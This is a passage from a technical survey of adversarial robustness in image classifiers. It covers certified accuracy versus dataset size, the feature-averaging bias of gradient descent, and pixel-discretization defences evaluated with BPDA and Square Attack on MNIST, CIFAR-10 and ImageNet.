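To measure the effect of dataset size without relying on attacks, Prach and Lampert used networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. In such a network, moving an image by an ℓ2 distance of t moves the vector of class scores by an ℓ2 distance of at most t, so the lead of one class over another shrinks by at most √2 · t. At their budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, a correct prediction is therefore guaranteed to withstand any perturbation within the budget if the correct class leads every other class by more than 0.2.

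These networks were trained on parts of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller sets to keep total computation equal. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy on test images by about 5 percentage points. Training longer on the same images helped much less. CIFAR-100 and MNIST seem to show the two ends of the same S-shaped curve. With few training images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 hardly rose, while on MNIST it levelled off near 100%.

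The full CIFAR-10 training set gave a certified accuracy of 62%. If the trend continued, 90% would require almost 50 times as many images, or about 2.4 million. Prach and Lampert also tried adding up to a million images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Accuracy kept rising, but the gains eventually shrank for networks of a fixed size. The best comparable network they cite, also trained with a million added generated images, reached 78.1%.

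The networks were flexible enough to be robust, but their robustness did not extend to new images. One of them fitted the CIFAR-10 training set with almost perfect certified accuracy even at a budget of 1, seven times the usual one. A single design could also reach either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending only on the loss function.

In the theorem's construction, the most useful value is too small for a robust classifier to rely on. Prach and Lampert looked for similarly small but useful detail in CIFAR-10 by training networks on images rebuilt from only some of the 3,072 principal components, which are numbered from most to least variance.

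| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | Certified accuracy, training images | Certified accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

An ordinary network reached 85% accuracy from components that hold 2% of the variance. Even the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, gave 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so these last components contribute an ℓ2 length of only about 0.2 to a typical image. Ordinary networks can therefore learn from detail that an attacker can mostly erase with a change of length 0.14.

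The combination of components 1–16 and 513–3,072 comes closest to the theorem's construction. A network can use the large components to fit many training images robustly, but it then generalizes badly, while the small components let it generalize well but not robustly. Including the middle components weakens the resemblance. Components 1–512 alone give 91% clean accuracy and 61% certified accuracy, almost as much as the full images, so most of the gap between accuracy and robustness remains without the finest detail.

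### How well robust training generalizes

Yang and colleagues found the same failure to generalize in networks trained with attacks. Of the six training methods they compared, adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training produced the most robust networks. TRADES penalizes a network when an attack changes its output, and robust self-training minimizes a mixture of clean and adversarial loss. The table shows results at a budget of 0.031. Dropout, a common way to improve generalization, switches off random parts of a network during training.

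| Dataset and method | Clean test accuracy | Under attack, training images | Under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| The same with dropout | 85.2% | 87.1% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| The same with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.7% | 79.9% | 54.2% |
| The same with dropout | 93.1% | 64.4% | 57.9% |
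| SVHN, TRADES | 91.8% | 82.0% | 58.1% |
| The same with dropout | 93.5% | 69.2% | 63.2% |

Without dropout, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 left a 50-point accuracy gap between training and test images under attack, compared with 16 points on clean images. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, the gap under attack was less than 3 points. Dropout narrowed the gap in every case, but for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 it did so by lowering accuracy on the attacked training images by 6 points, without raising it on the test images.

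Yang and colleagues had proved that a robust classifier can have scores that change slowly around each image, so they also measured how fast the networks' outputs changed near test images. The rate was 426 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 after TRADES. Robust training therefore produces much smoother networks, and they conclude that poor generalization is a major remaining obstacle. Longer training can make generalization worse. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 experiment in which accuracy on attacked test images peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell as training continued.

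Larger training sets have since raised robust accuracy considerably. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% against perturbations of up to 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), adding 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first.

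The higher 75.28% in Bunzel's survey is for a variant of this model that adds a step called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. That score comes from AutoAttack alone. RobustBench reports that an attack with BPDA lowers it to 73.10%, slightly below the leading model's score. The best ImageNet model in the survey (62.12% robust accuracy) also uses MeanSparse, so a BPDA attack might lower its score too.

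The robust models in Bunzel's survey average 7.6 points less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points less on ImageNet, than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. More data and computation may not close the remaining gap in robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the effects of model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic images, and they predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% with current methods, even with unlimited computation.

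### The bias of gradient descent

Training can also produce a fragile network even when the data allow a robust one. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Feature Averaging* for data made of k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres are perpendicular to each other and have length √d, and the points scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Each cluster belongs to either the positive or the negative class. Gradient descent leads a two-layer network to respond to the average of the centres in each class. This network is almost perfectly accurate but withstands only input changes of order √(d/k), while other networks of the same type withstand changes of order √d.

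The reason is easy to see with ten clusters, five in each class, in 3,072 dimensions. Each centre then has a length of √3072, or about 55.4. The averaging network in effect computes two numbers. The positive response is the input's dot product with the sum of the five positive centres, the negative response uses the five negative centres in the same way, and the larger response decides the class. (The network replaces negative responses with zero, which makes no difference here.)

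1. Place an input exactly at one of the positive centres. Its dot product with that centre is 55.4² = 3,072. All the other centres are perpendicular to it and contribute nothing, so the positive response leads by 3,072 to 0.
2. The attacker moves the input a distance s away from each of the five positive centres, and a distance s towards each of the five negative ones. Each of these ten moves reduces the lead by 55.4 · s, so together they reduce it by 554 · s.
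3. The lead disappears when s is 3,072/554, or about 5.54.
4. The ten moves are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their combined length is √10 · 5.54, or about 17.5. This equals √(d/10).

With k clusters, the attacker makes k moves of length √d/k each, and their combined length is √(d/k). Their effects on the lead add up in full, but their combined length grows only with the square root of their number, so the attacker needs a smaller total change when there are more clusters.

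A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest centre is much harder to fool. Any two centres are √2 · 55.4 = 78.4 apart, so the attacker has to move an input about 39.2 to get halfway to a centre of the other class. That is 2.2 times as far as for the averaging network, and with a thousand clusters it would be 22 times as far. A two-layer network can be similarly robust if it has a separate neuron for each cluster and ignores weak responses. The ten small moves would reduce the correct neuron's response by only 10% and raise each negative neuron's response to 10% of its full strength.

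Gradient descent doesn't find this network because the training labels don't favour it. Roughly speaking, each step adds a little of every positive example to the weights of the positive neurons that respond to it. The clusters are equally common, so they contribute equally, and the weights end up near their average. The network then classifies the training examples correctly, and telling clusters of the same class apart would do little to reduce the loss.

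Vardi and colleagues (2022) studied individual data points that are nearly perpendicular, and Frei and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to clusters. Both groups proved that training leads two-layer networks to accurate but fragile solutions even though robust networks exist. Min and Vidal (2024) then conjectured that the trained networks average the cluster centres. Li and colleagues proved this conjecture for a finite number of training steps in networks whose second layer stays fixed during training.

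The proof assumes that the number of dimensions is at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that means billions of dimensions, depending on the constant. But the effect doesn't seem to require so many. In a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training examples, the weights still aligned about equally with all five cluster centres of a class.

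Li and colleagues propose fixing this by labelling each training example with its cluster instead of just its class. They prove that gradient descent then aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and that adding up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class gives a classifier that withstands changes of order √d. With cluster labels, gradient descent happens to be biased towards this robust solution, but the labels alone don't guarantee it. Li and colleagues construct another network that identifies every cluster correctly but is as fragile as the averaging one.

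One test of the idea on real images treated the ten original classes as the clusters. On MNIST, the task was to separate odd digits from even ones, and on CIFAR-10 it was to separate the first five classes from the last five. For each task, one network was trained with two labels and another with all ten, and the ten-class scores were then converted into a two-class answer. On both datasets, the network trained with ten labels was more accurate than the one trained with two under PGD attacks as the ℓ2 budget grew.

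This comparison supports the theory, but finer labels are far from a complete defence. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train with all ten labels, and the one that Yang and colleagues tested misclassified every image under attack at 0.031. Real classes are also not compact clusters around perpendicular centres. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks merge features within a class as well, combining many distinct, meaningful parts of an object into one fragile signal. They cite experiments consistent with this, in which labels for the parts of objects made recognition substantially more robust.

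## Rounding pixels to a few values, tested under white-box attack

Pixel discretization rounds each pixel to the nearest codeword. Unlike finer labels, which change what a network learns, it can leave the network unchanged. It relies on a simpler kind of structure, the tendency of single pixel values to cluster.

### Codewords that ignore the data

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduced the colour depth of images by storing each pixel value with fewer bits. To keep i bits, they multiplied a value between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, rounded to a whole number, then divided by 2ⁱ − 1. One bit leaves the values 0 and 1, with a cutoff at 0.5. Four bits leave 16 values, spaced 17/255 apart.

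On MNIST, rounding to one bit lowered clean accuracy only from 99.43% to 99.33%. Most MNIST pixels start below 0.2 or above 0.8, so a change of 0.3 can't move them across the 0.5 cutoff. One attack, with an average ℓ∞ size of about 0.25, fooled the undefended network on all 100 images tried, and rounding restored the correct label every time. Another attack changed about 5% of the pixels by almost the full range from black to white. Rounding can't reverse such changes, and accuracy stayed at zero. On CIFAR-10, rounding to four bits raised the average accuracy over eleven attacks from 2% to 45%.

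None of these attackers knew about the rounding. Xu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker allowed to turn the whole image grey can set each pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, and so choose exactly which black-and-white picture the network receives. They proposed rounding as part of a detector rather than as a defence on its own. The detector compares the network's outputs before and after rounding or smoothing the image. Against attackers unaware of it, the detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on about 5% of ordinary images.

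Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, also rounded pixels, but they encoded each pixel as a row of binary digits, with more ones for brighter pixels. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Some researchers blamed adversarial examples on networks responding almost linearly to pixels, and the encoding was meant to prevent this. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to raise the best accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%.

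The attack behind that figure searched over the binary digits. Athalye and colleagues instead used BPDA, replacing each digit's jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp when they computed the gradient. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell to 30% with adversarial training and to 0% without it. The same adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because it had trained against a weak attack. An earlier sign of this weakness was that adversarial examples made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at about 80%.

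BPDA also defeated colour-depth reduction by approximating rounding with the identity function. Chen and colleagues later confirmed this on CIFAR-10. They rounded every colour value to 0 or 1 and adversarially trained a network on the rounded images. The network reached 78.4% accuracy on clean images but only 38.3% under attack at 8/255. Ding and colleagues had also trained on two-valued CIFAR-10 images, and measured 79.7% accuracy under attack at the same budget. Their figure is higher mainly because their attacker had to start from the rounded image rather than the original photograph.

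### Choosing codewords from the data

Colour-depth reduction and thermometer encoding use the same codewords for every dataset. Chen and colleagues asked whether codewords fitted to the data would be more robust. They required the codewords to be separable, meaning far enough apart that a small change to a pixel does not alter its codeword, and representative, meaning that some classifier can still label the rounded images accurately.

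Their main algorithm chooses k codewords from the training images:

1. Collect all the pixels. In a colour image, each pixel is a triple of red, green and blue values, so a codeword is a colour.
2. Count how often each exact value or colour occurs, and make the most common one a codeword.
3. Delete every pixel within a distance r of that codeword.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining pixels until there are k codewords.

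On MNIST, with r = 0.6, the first codeword is black. Deleting everything within 0.6 of black leaves only bright pixels, so the second codeword is close to white.

The deletion step leaves any two codewords more than r apart, so a pixel that lies exactly on a codeword is still rounded to it after any ℓ∞ change of up to r/2. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used r = 16/255 with 300 codewords, which makes such a pixel safe at the usual attack budget of 8/255. But few pixels in a photograph match one of 300 colours exactly, and a pixel halfway between two codewords has no protection.

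A second algorithm, k-medoids, puts more weight on representing the data. It starts with k random pixels as codewords. It then tries replacing each codeword with each of the other pixels, and keeps the replacement if this reduces the total distance from all pixels to their nearest codewords. It does nothing to keep the codewords apart. Chen and colleagues also tried k-means, but it did worse, which they attribute to its sensitivity to outliers.

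To attack the defence, they used BPDA with a smooth stand-in for rounding. It replaces a pixel x with a weighted average of all the codewords c₁, …, cₖ:

g(x) = Σ cₜ · exp(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σ exp(−α|x − cₜ|).

The nearest codeword has the largest weight, and g approaches true rounding as α grows. With codewords 0 and 1 and α = 10, the value used for MNIST, g maps a pixel at 0.4 to 0.12 and one at 0.6 to 0.88. True rounding would map them to 0 and 1.

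For greyscale images and an ℓ∞ budget, this refinement makes almost no difference. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient in this case, and g doesn't change the sign because it always increases with x. Using the identity function instead would give the same attack. The shape of g does matter under an ℓ2 budget, where the attack also uses the size of the gradient.

### Results on five datasets

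Chen and colleagues tested the defense on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table shows their results with the first algorithm. The base models were trained on unrounded images, with either standard or adversarial training, and were given rounded images only at test time.

| Images | Base model's training | Budget | Codewords | Clean, no rounding | Clean, rounded | Attacked, no rounding | Attacked, rounded |
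|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.3 | 2 | 99.17% | 98.81% | 0.00% | 75.35% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.3 | 2 | 98.40% | 98.17% | 92.72% | 97.24% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 0.1 | 2 | 91.18% | 77.18% | 0.00% | 38.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 0.1 | 2 | 86.26% | 82.68% | 71.53% | 66.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 2/255 | 300 | 95.01% | 91.30% | 4.20% | 7.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 8/255 | 300 | 87.25% | 87.30% | 45.50% | 46.90% |
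| GTSRB | Ordinary | 8/255 | 300 | 97.35% | 96.80% | 7.83% | 16.22% |
| GTSRB | Adversarial | 8/255 | 300 | 94.11% | 93.96% | 74.34% | 75.31% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 1/255 | 300 | 94.50% | 89.30% | 27.50% | 34.80% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 4/255 | 300 | 96.40% | 94.20% | 5.20% | 13.30% |

On MNIST, rounding makes both networks much more accurate under attack. The ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong without rounding and three quarters of them right with it, and the adversarially trained network's error rate drops from 7.3% to 2.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but more shades of grey, rounding lowers the ordinary network's clean accuracy by 14 points and makes the adversarially trained network less accurate under attack.

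On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the adversarially trained networks gain 1.4 points or less. BPDA uses approximate gradients, while PGD on an unrounded network uses exact ones, so gains this small may only reflect a slightly weaker attack. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network still fails on more than 92% of images at a quarter of the usual budget.

The ImageNet gains are larger but less reliable. The attack on the ordinary network took a single step, which is a weak test. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, ran a ten-step attack on an ordinary network of the same design, using images from the same competition. That network kept 16.0% accuracy at 1/255, compared with 27.5% in the table. The adversarially trained ImageNet network was trained only against one-step attacks, which explains its 5.2% accuracy under a ten-step attack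 and leaves a lot of room for improvement.

Fitting the codewords to the data rarely beat simple rounding. On MNIST, rounding to 0 and 1 gave accuracies within 0.1 points of those from fitted codewords, because the pixels already cluster near those two values. On CIFAR-10, rounding each colour value to 16 levels gave the adversarially trained network 47.11% accuracy under attack, compared with 46.90% for 300 fitted colours. On ImageNet, however, fitted colours improved accuracy by a few points.

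The benefit was clearest on Fashion-MNIST with k-medoids. With two codewords from that algorithm, the adversarially trained network reached 73.63% accuracy under attack, 7 points more than with two from the first algorithm and 2 points more than with no rounding. Codewords chosen from the data can therefore work better when pixel values cluster away from pure black and white.

### The number of codewords

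Using fewer codewords improves separability but worsens representativity. For example, when colour-depth reduction uses 16 levels per colour, a pixel value has to move at most 9/255 to round to a different level. A budget of 8/255 is enough for every value except those exactly on a level. Even at 2/255, 4 of every 17 possible values can cross a cutoff, which changes the rounded value by 17/255. With two levels, only 16 of the 256 possible values can cross at 8/255, but the image loses most of its colour information and each crossing changes the rounded value from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

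The table shows the same conflict for fitted codewords on CIFAR-10. The retrained network is an ordinary network trained further on rounded images. The attack budget is 2/255 for both ordinary networks and 8/255 for the adversarially trained one.

| Codewords | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Retrained, clean | Retrained, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
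| 2 | 24.2% | 15.9% | 68.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 42.7% | 16.4% | 81.6% | 43.4% | 78.3% | 34.7% |
| 50 | 67.7% | 12.5% | 89.7% | 37.1% | 84.3% | 39.5% |
| 300 | 91.3% | 7.6% | 94.4% | 20.5% | 87.3% | 46.9% |
| No rounding | 95.0% | 4.2% | – | – | 87.3% | 45.5% |

For the ordinary networks, using fewer codewords increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Retraining greatly improves this tradeoff because the network learns to classify coarse images. With two codewords, however, the retrained network still loses over 26 points of clean accuracy while resisting half of the attacks at a small budget.

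The adversarially trained network does better under attack with more codewords, so its best setting is one where rounding changes very little. Chen and colleagues suggest that its images already lie further from the class boundaries, so moving the codewords closer together does not help the attacker much, while the extra detail helps the network.

Adversarial training on rounded images didn't resolve the conflict. With 50 codewords, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. Networks that receive unrounded images show a similar gap. On MNIST, adversarial retraining on rounded images lowered accuracy under attack from 97.24% to 92.80%.

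### A second attack, without gradients

All these figures are upper bounds from one kind of attack. In *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020) repeated several of the experiments and added Square Attack. This attack is a random search that needs only the network's output scores, so a step with zero gradient does not obstruct it. They ran it for 1,000 iterations on 500 images per dataset.

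An ordinary MNIST network retrained on rounded digits kept 79.79% accuracy under the attack of Chen and colleagues at a budget of 0.3, but only 1.6% under Square Attack. The corresponding Fashion-MNIST network kept 47.63% and 7.2%, respectively. The gap probably arises because these networks were trained on images with only two pixel values. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to such an image, but an attacker can only switch pixels between the two values, which may have a very different effect.

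The results in the first table, for networks that had not trained on rounded images, are less doubtful. For an ordinary MNIST network of this kind, Feng and colleagues measured 77.37% accuracy under BPDA and 78.0% under Square Attack. The agreement between the two attacks is reassuring, but the measurements are still only upper bounds on the network's worst-case accuracy. At this budget, Chen and colleagues could certify only 4.3% of test images, even with an adversarially trained base model.

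Rounding also seems to help adversarially trained MNIST networks less than results under gradient attacks suggested. In tests by Feng and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 87.5% to 93.9% under gradient attacks, but only from 83.8% to 87.0% under Square Attack. The tests used 500 images, so a 3-point difference could be partly due to chance. Under an ℓ2 budget, the rounded network's accuracy was 28.75% with BPDA and 13.0% with Square Attack, so the gradient attack was clearly too weak there.

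With 300 codewords, Feng and colleagues measured at most 0.1% accuracy under attack for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at the full budget of 8/255, with or without retraining. This is so close to zero that it can't overestimate the networks' robustness by much.

### Noise before rounding

Zhang and Liang's randomized discretization blurs the cutoffs between codewords and chooses new codewords for each image. It samples 100 pixels from the image, adds noise to them and selects a few that are far apart as codewords. It then adds normally distributed noise to every pixel and replaces each with the nearest codeword. The base model needs no retraining.

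Suppose the codewords are 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, and an attacker moves a pixel from 0.45 to 0.55. Without noise, its rounded value changes from 0 to 1. With noise, the chance that it rounds to 1 rises from 37% to 63%. The attacker can shift the odds for pixels near the cutoff but no longer controls the outcome, and pixels close to a codeword hardly change.

On MNIST, this raised an ordinary network's accuracy at a budget of 0.1 from 12.0% to 94.4%. But the noise made an adversarially trained MNIST network less robust, perhaps because that network was already well suited to unaltered digits. The next table shows the results for an ordinary ImageNet network.

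| Defence | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Noise only | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise, then rounding | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Noise, then smooth rounding | 60.7% | 48.3% | 28.3% |

At a budget of 1/255, noise alone does as well as noise with rounding, but at larger budgets rounding helps a good deal. Accuracy with smooth rounding fell by 9 to 15 points when all images shared eight fixed colours instead of having codewords chosen for each image. The defence also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 97.1% to 88.6% in a version with less noise and an adversarially trained base model.

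These numbers come from an attack run by the defence's designers, Zhang and Liang. Each of the attack's ten steps averaged the gradient over 100 random draws of the noise, which made it considerably stronger than using a single draw. But ten steps are few, since Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 as needed. Zhang and Liang also tested true rounding only with adversarial examples made for the smooth version. Athalye and colleagues had found that attacking a smooth copy was many times less effective against thermometer encoding than BPDA, which keeps the real rounding in the forward pass. The row for smooth rounding is therefore more trustworthy, because that attack followed the defence's own gradient.

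Zhang and Liang also derived a certificate based on the margin, which is the probability that the randomized classifier gives the right label minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. An attack can lower the margin by at most √(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the attack changes the distribution of processed images. For noise alone, √(2D) is at most ε√n/σ, where n is the number of pixel values and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

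For a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, which has 268,203 values, the bound on the loss of margin is about 16 when σ = 32/255 and the budget is 1/255. A margin can never exceed 1, so the certificate cannot guarantee anything unless the budget is below about 0.06/255. Rounding cuts the bound on D to about a third, but this raises the limit only to about 0.1/255. The certificate is more useful on MNIST. When images were shrunk before rounding, certified accuracy was higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack at every budget tested.

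### A codebook for each image

Feng and colleagues argue that a single image can have well-separated colours even if its dataset does not. A stop sign is mostly red and white, and a flamingo in front of water needs pink and blue. A codebook shared by all images must include both red and pink, which lie close together, while each of these two images needs only one of them.

They prove the advantage for a variant of MNIST in which every digit has exactly two grey levels, at least w apart, but the levels differ between images. The defence finds the darkest and lightest pixels and places the cutoff halfway between them. If the levels are 100 and 180 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 19, the dark pixels end up between 81 and 119 and the light ones between 161 and 199. The cutoff then lies between 121 and 159, so it always separates the two groups. In general,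 the defence recovers the original digit if every pixel changes by less than w/4.

With fixed codewords, some of these images have a grey level right at a cutoff, so changing some pixels in a uniform area by 1/255 makes them round to a different value from the rest. There is therefore no general guarantee that small changes leave the rounded image the same, though this doesn't prove that a classifier must get the image wrong.

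For photographs, Feng and colleagues group similar colours with a version of k-means, then go through the resulting colours and build a codebook, keeping only those at least three times the attack budget apart from the ones already kept. Attackers can influence the codebook because the defence computes it from the altered image. To limit this, the full method first blurs the image, strongly in smooth areas and lightly along edges. They adversarially trained networks on the processed images.

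The experiments used CIFAR-10, RESISC45 (aerial and satellite photographs in 45 classes) and Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes). The perturbation limit was 4/255 for Imagenette and about 8/255 for the others. The PGD attacks used BPDA to approximate gradients through the rounding.

| Images | Attack | No rounding | Fixed codebook | Codebook per image | Per image, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
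| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 51.7% | 52.9% | 50.1% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 62.6% | 58.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| RESISC45 | PGD | 43.9% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 53.3% |
| RESISC45 | Square | 63.8% | 63.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Imagenette | PGD | 76.0% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 80.7% |
| Imagenette | Square | 89.2% | 88.4% | 91.0% | 91.4% |

The new codebooks do not help on CIFAR-10, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its low resolution. On Imagenette, the full method gains almost 5 points under PGD and 2 under Square Attack. RESISC45 shows the largest gain under PGD, 9 points, but under Square Attack the defended network is 13 points less accurate than the undefended one. If each network is judged by its lower accuracy under the two attacks, the defended one is still ahead, by 50.6% to 43.9%. On this dataset, PGD is far stronger than Square Attack against the undefended network, as expected of an attack that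 uses the weights, but slightly weaker against the full defence. This suggests that blurring and rounding interfered with the gradients, and a better attack might remove the gain.

The ℓ2 results raise the same doubt. Feng and colleagues chose an ℓ2 budget large enough to include every change that the ℓ∞ budget allows, and many larger changes to individual pixels. On RESISC45, PGD with this budget lowered the undefended network's accuracy to 12.1% but the full defence's only to 52.4%, less than a point below its ℓ∞ result. They attribute this to blurring, which erases isolated changes, and rounding, which then restores the original colour. This may be part of the reason, but Athalye and colleagues list an attack that barely improves with a much larger budget as a sign of obfuscated gradients. Feng and colleagues tried several other gradient attacks without doing better, which is only weak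 evidence of robustness.

### Rounding larger pieces of an image

Chen and colleagues note that their arguments also apply to defences whose codewords are whole patches rather than single colours. One such defence, image quilting, rebuilds an image from small patches taken from a collection of clean pictures that acts as a very large codebook. Athalye and colleagues attacked it on ImageNet, using BPDA for the replacement step and averaging gradients over the defence's random choices. They made the network output their chosen wrong label for every image, at the smallest budget that quilting's designers had considered.

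MeanSparse applies a similar idea inside the network, replacing feature values close to their average with that average. It also scored lower when the attack used BPDA.

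## Proofs and counts that explain why rounding holds on MNIST and not on CIFAR-10

With two codewords, an adversarially trained MNIST network kept 97.24% accuracy under a gradient attack at a budget of 0.3, but this is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. To get a lower bound, Chen and colleagues first proved that rounding works on idealized images, then devised a certificate for real images.

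### Images made from a few distant colours

The idealized model has a short list of true codewords, any two of which are at least Γ apart. Each image starts as a skeleton, in which every pixel is exactly one of the codewords. Noise then moves each pixel by at most Γ/8, and small shifts are more likely than large ones. The codewords are equally common overall, and skeletons can relate to labels in any way.

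The defender doesn't know the true codewords but can estimate them by counting pixels, because the values without noise are the most common. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their codebook algorithm finds one codeword within distance ν of each true one. With k codewords and plenty of training pixels, ν is about σ√(ln k), where σ measures the spread of the noise.

Their main result covers every change of up to 5ν, provided Γ exceeds 16ν. The defended classifier's robust accuracy is then at least the base model's accuracy on skeletons whose codewords have each been shifted by up to ν in the most harmful way. Under this condition, a base model that tolerates codeword errors of up to ν is enough to defend against changes of up to 5ν.

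The proof adds up distances, which are easiest to follow in units of Γ/16:

1. Noise moves a pixel at most 2 units from its true codeword.
2. The attacker moves it less than 5 units further, because 5ν is less than 5Γ/16.
3. The codeword that the algorithm found is less than 1 unit from the true one.
4. The pixel is therefore less than 8 units from the right codeword in the codebook. The true codewords are at least 16 units apart, so it is more than 8 units from every other one, and it rounds correctly.

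For example, if the true codewords are 0 and 1, then Γ = 1. If ν = 0.06, the condition holds because 16ν = 0.96, and the result covers changes of up to 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a fivefold increase in robustness, but the factor of five depends on the constants they chose. The same calculation works for any change up to 5Γ/16, however small ν is. The attacker also cannot change the rounded image in this model. The only remaining error is the fixed difference between the true codewords and those in the codebook, so a base model trained on rounded images would need no robustness of its own.

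The guarantee is weaker if the defence computes its codewords from the attacked image, as Feng and colleagues proposed. For noiseless images with two grey levels, their guarantee covers changes below Γ/4, while fixed codewords at exactly those levels withstand any change below Γ/2.

Real digits do not quite fit the model. With codewords 0 and 1, every pixel would have to lie below 0.125 or above 0.875, but the edges of pen strokes contain greys. Chen and colleagues note that the noise only has to be small with high probability. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if each pixel independently had even a 1% chance of breaking the limit, fewer than one image in 2,000 would have every pixel within it. Applying the model to real images therefore requires checking what an attacker can do with the pixels that break the limit.

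### Checking every possible rounded image

The certificate starts by listing the codewords to which an attacker could push each pixel. An attack with budget ε can increase a pixel's distance to its nearest codeword by at most ε and reduce its distance to any other codeword by at most ε. Another codeword can therefore become the nearest only if it was at most 2ε farther away before the attack. The list contains the nearest codeword and all others that meet this condition.

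Every rounded image the attacker can produce combines one codeword from each pixel's list. If the base model labels every combination correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed on the original image.

With codewords 0 (black) and 1 (white), a pixel at 0.35 is 0.35 from black and 0.65 from white. The difference is 0.30, so at ε = 0.1 the pixel always rounds to black. A pixel at 0.45 has a difference of only 0.10, so both codewords are on its list. A pixel can round to either codeword if it lies within ε of 0.5, which is between 0.4 and 0.6 at ε = 0.1 and between 0.2 and 0.8 at ε = 0.3.

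An image with 10 doubtful pixels has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and one with 30 has about a billion. Chen and colleagues therefore skipped images with too many combinations. They tested all 10,000 MNIST test images with an adversarially trained base model and two codewords.

| Budget | Most combinations checked | Certified | A combination got a wrong label | Too many combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
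| 0 | 1 | 98.10% | 1.90% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 2³⁰ | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 2³⁰ | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 2²⁶ | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 2²⁵ | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 2²⁵ | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.30 | 2²⁵ | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

With only two grey levels, the lists are exact. An ℓ∞ attacker can change each pixel independently and so can produce every combination on the lists, and the attack succeeds if any of them gets a wrong label. Whenever the check finishes on an image, it therefore determines whether an attack can succeed. At a budget of 0.1, it finished on all but 1.3% of the images, so the robust accuracy on this test set is between 96.43% and 97.73% for any attack within that budget.

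At a budget of 0.3, certified accuracy fell to 4.31% because the check never ran on 95.67% of the images. It ran on 433 digits, and 431 passed. Those digits had at most 25 doubtful pixels, which gave the attacker unusually little choice, so the rest may not pass at the same rate. Robust accuracy at this budget is somewhere between 4.31% and 97.24%, the share of images that survived the gradient attack. The lower limit on combinations may also explain part of the earlier drop, between budgets of 0.1 and 0.15.

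### Proofs that do not list the combinations

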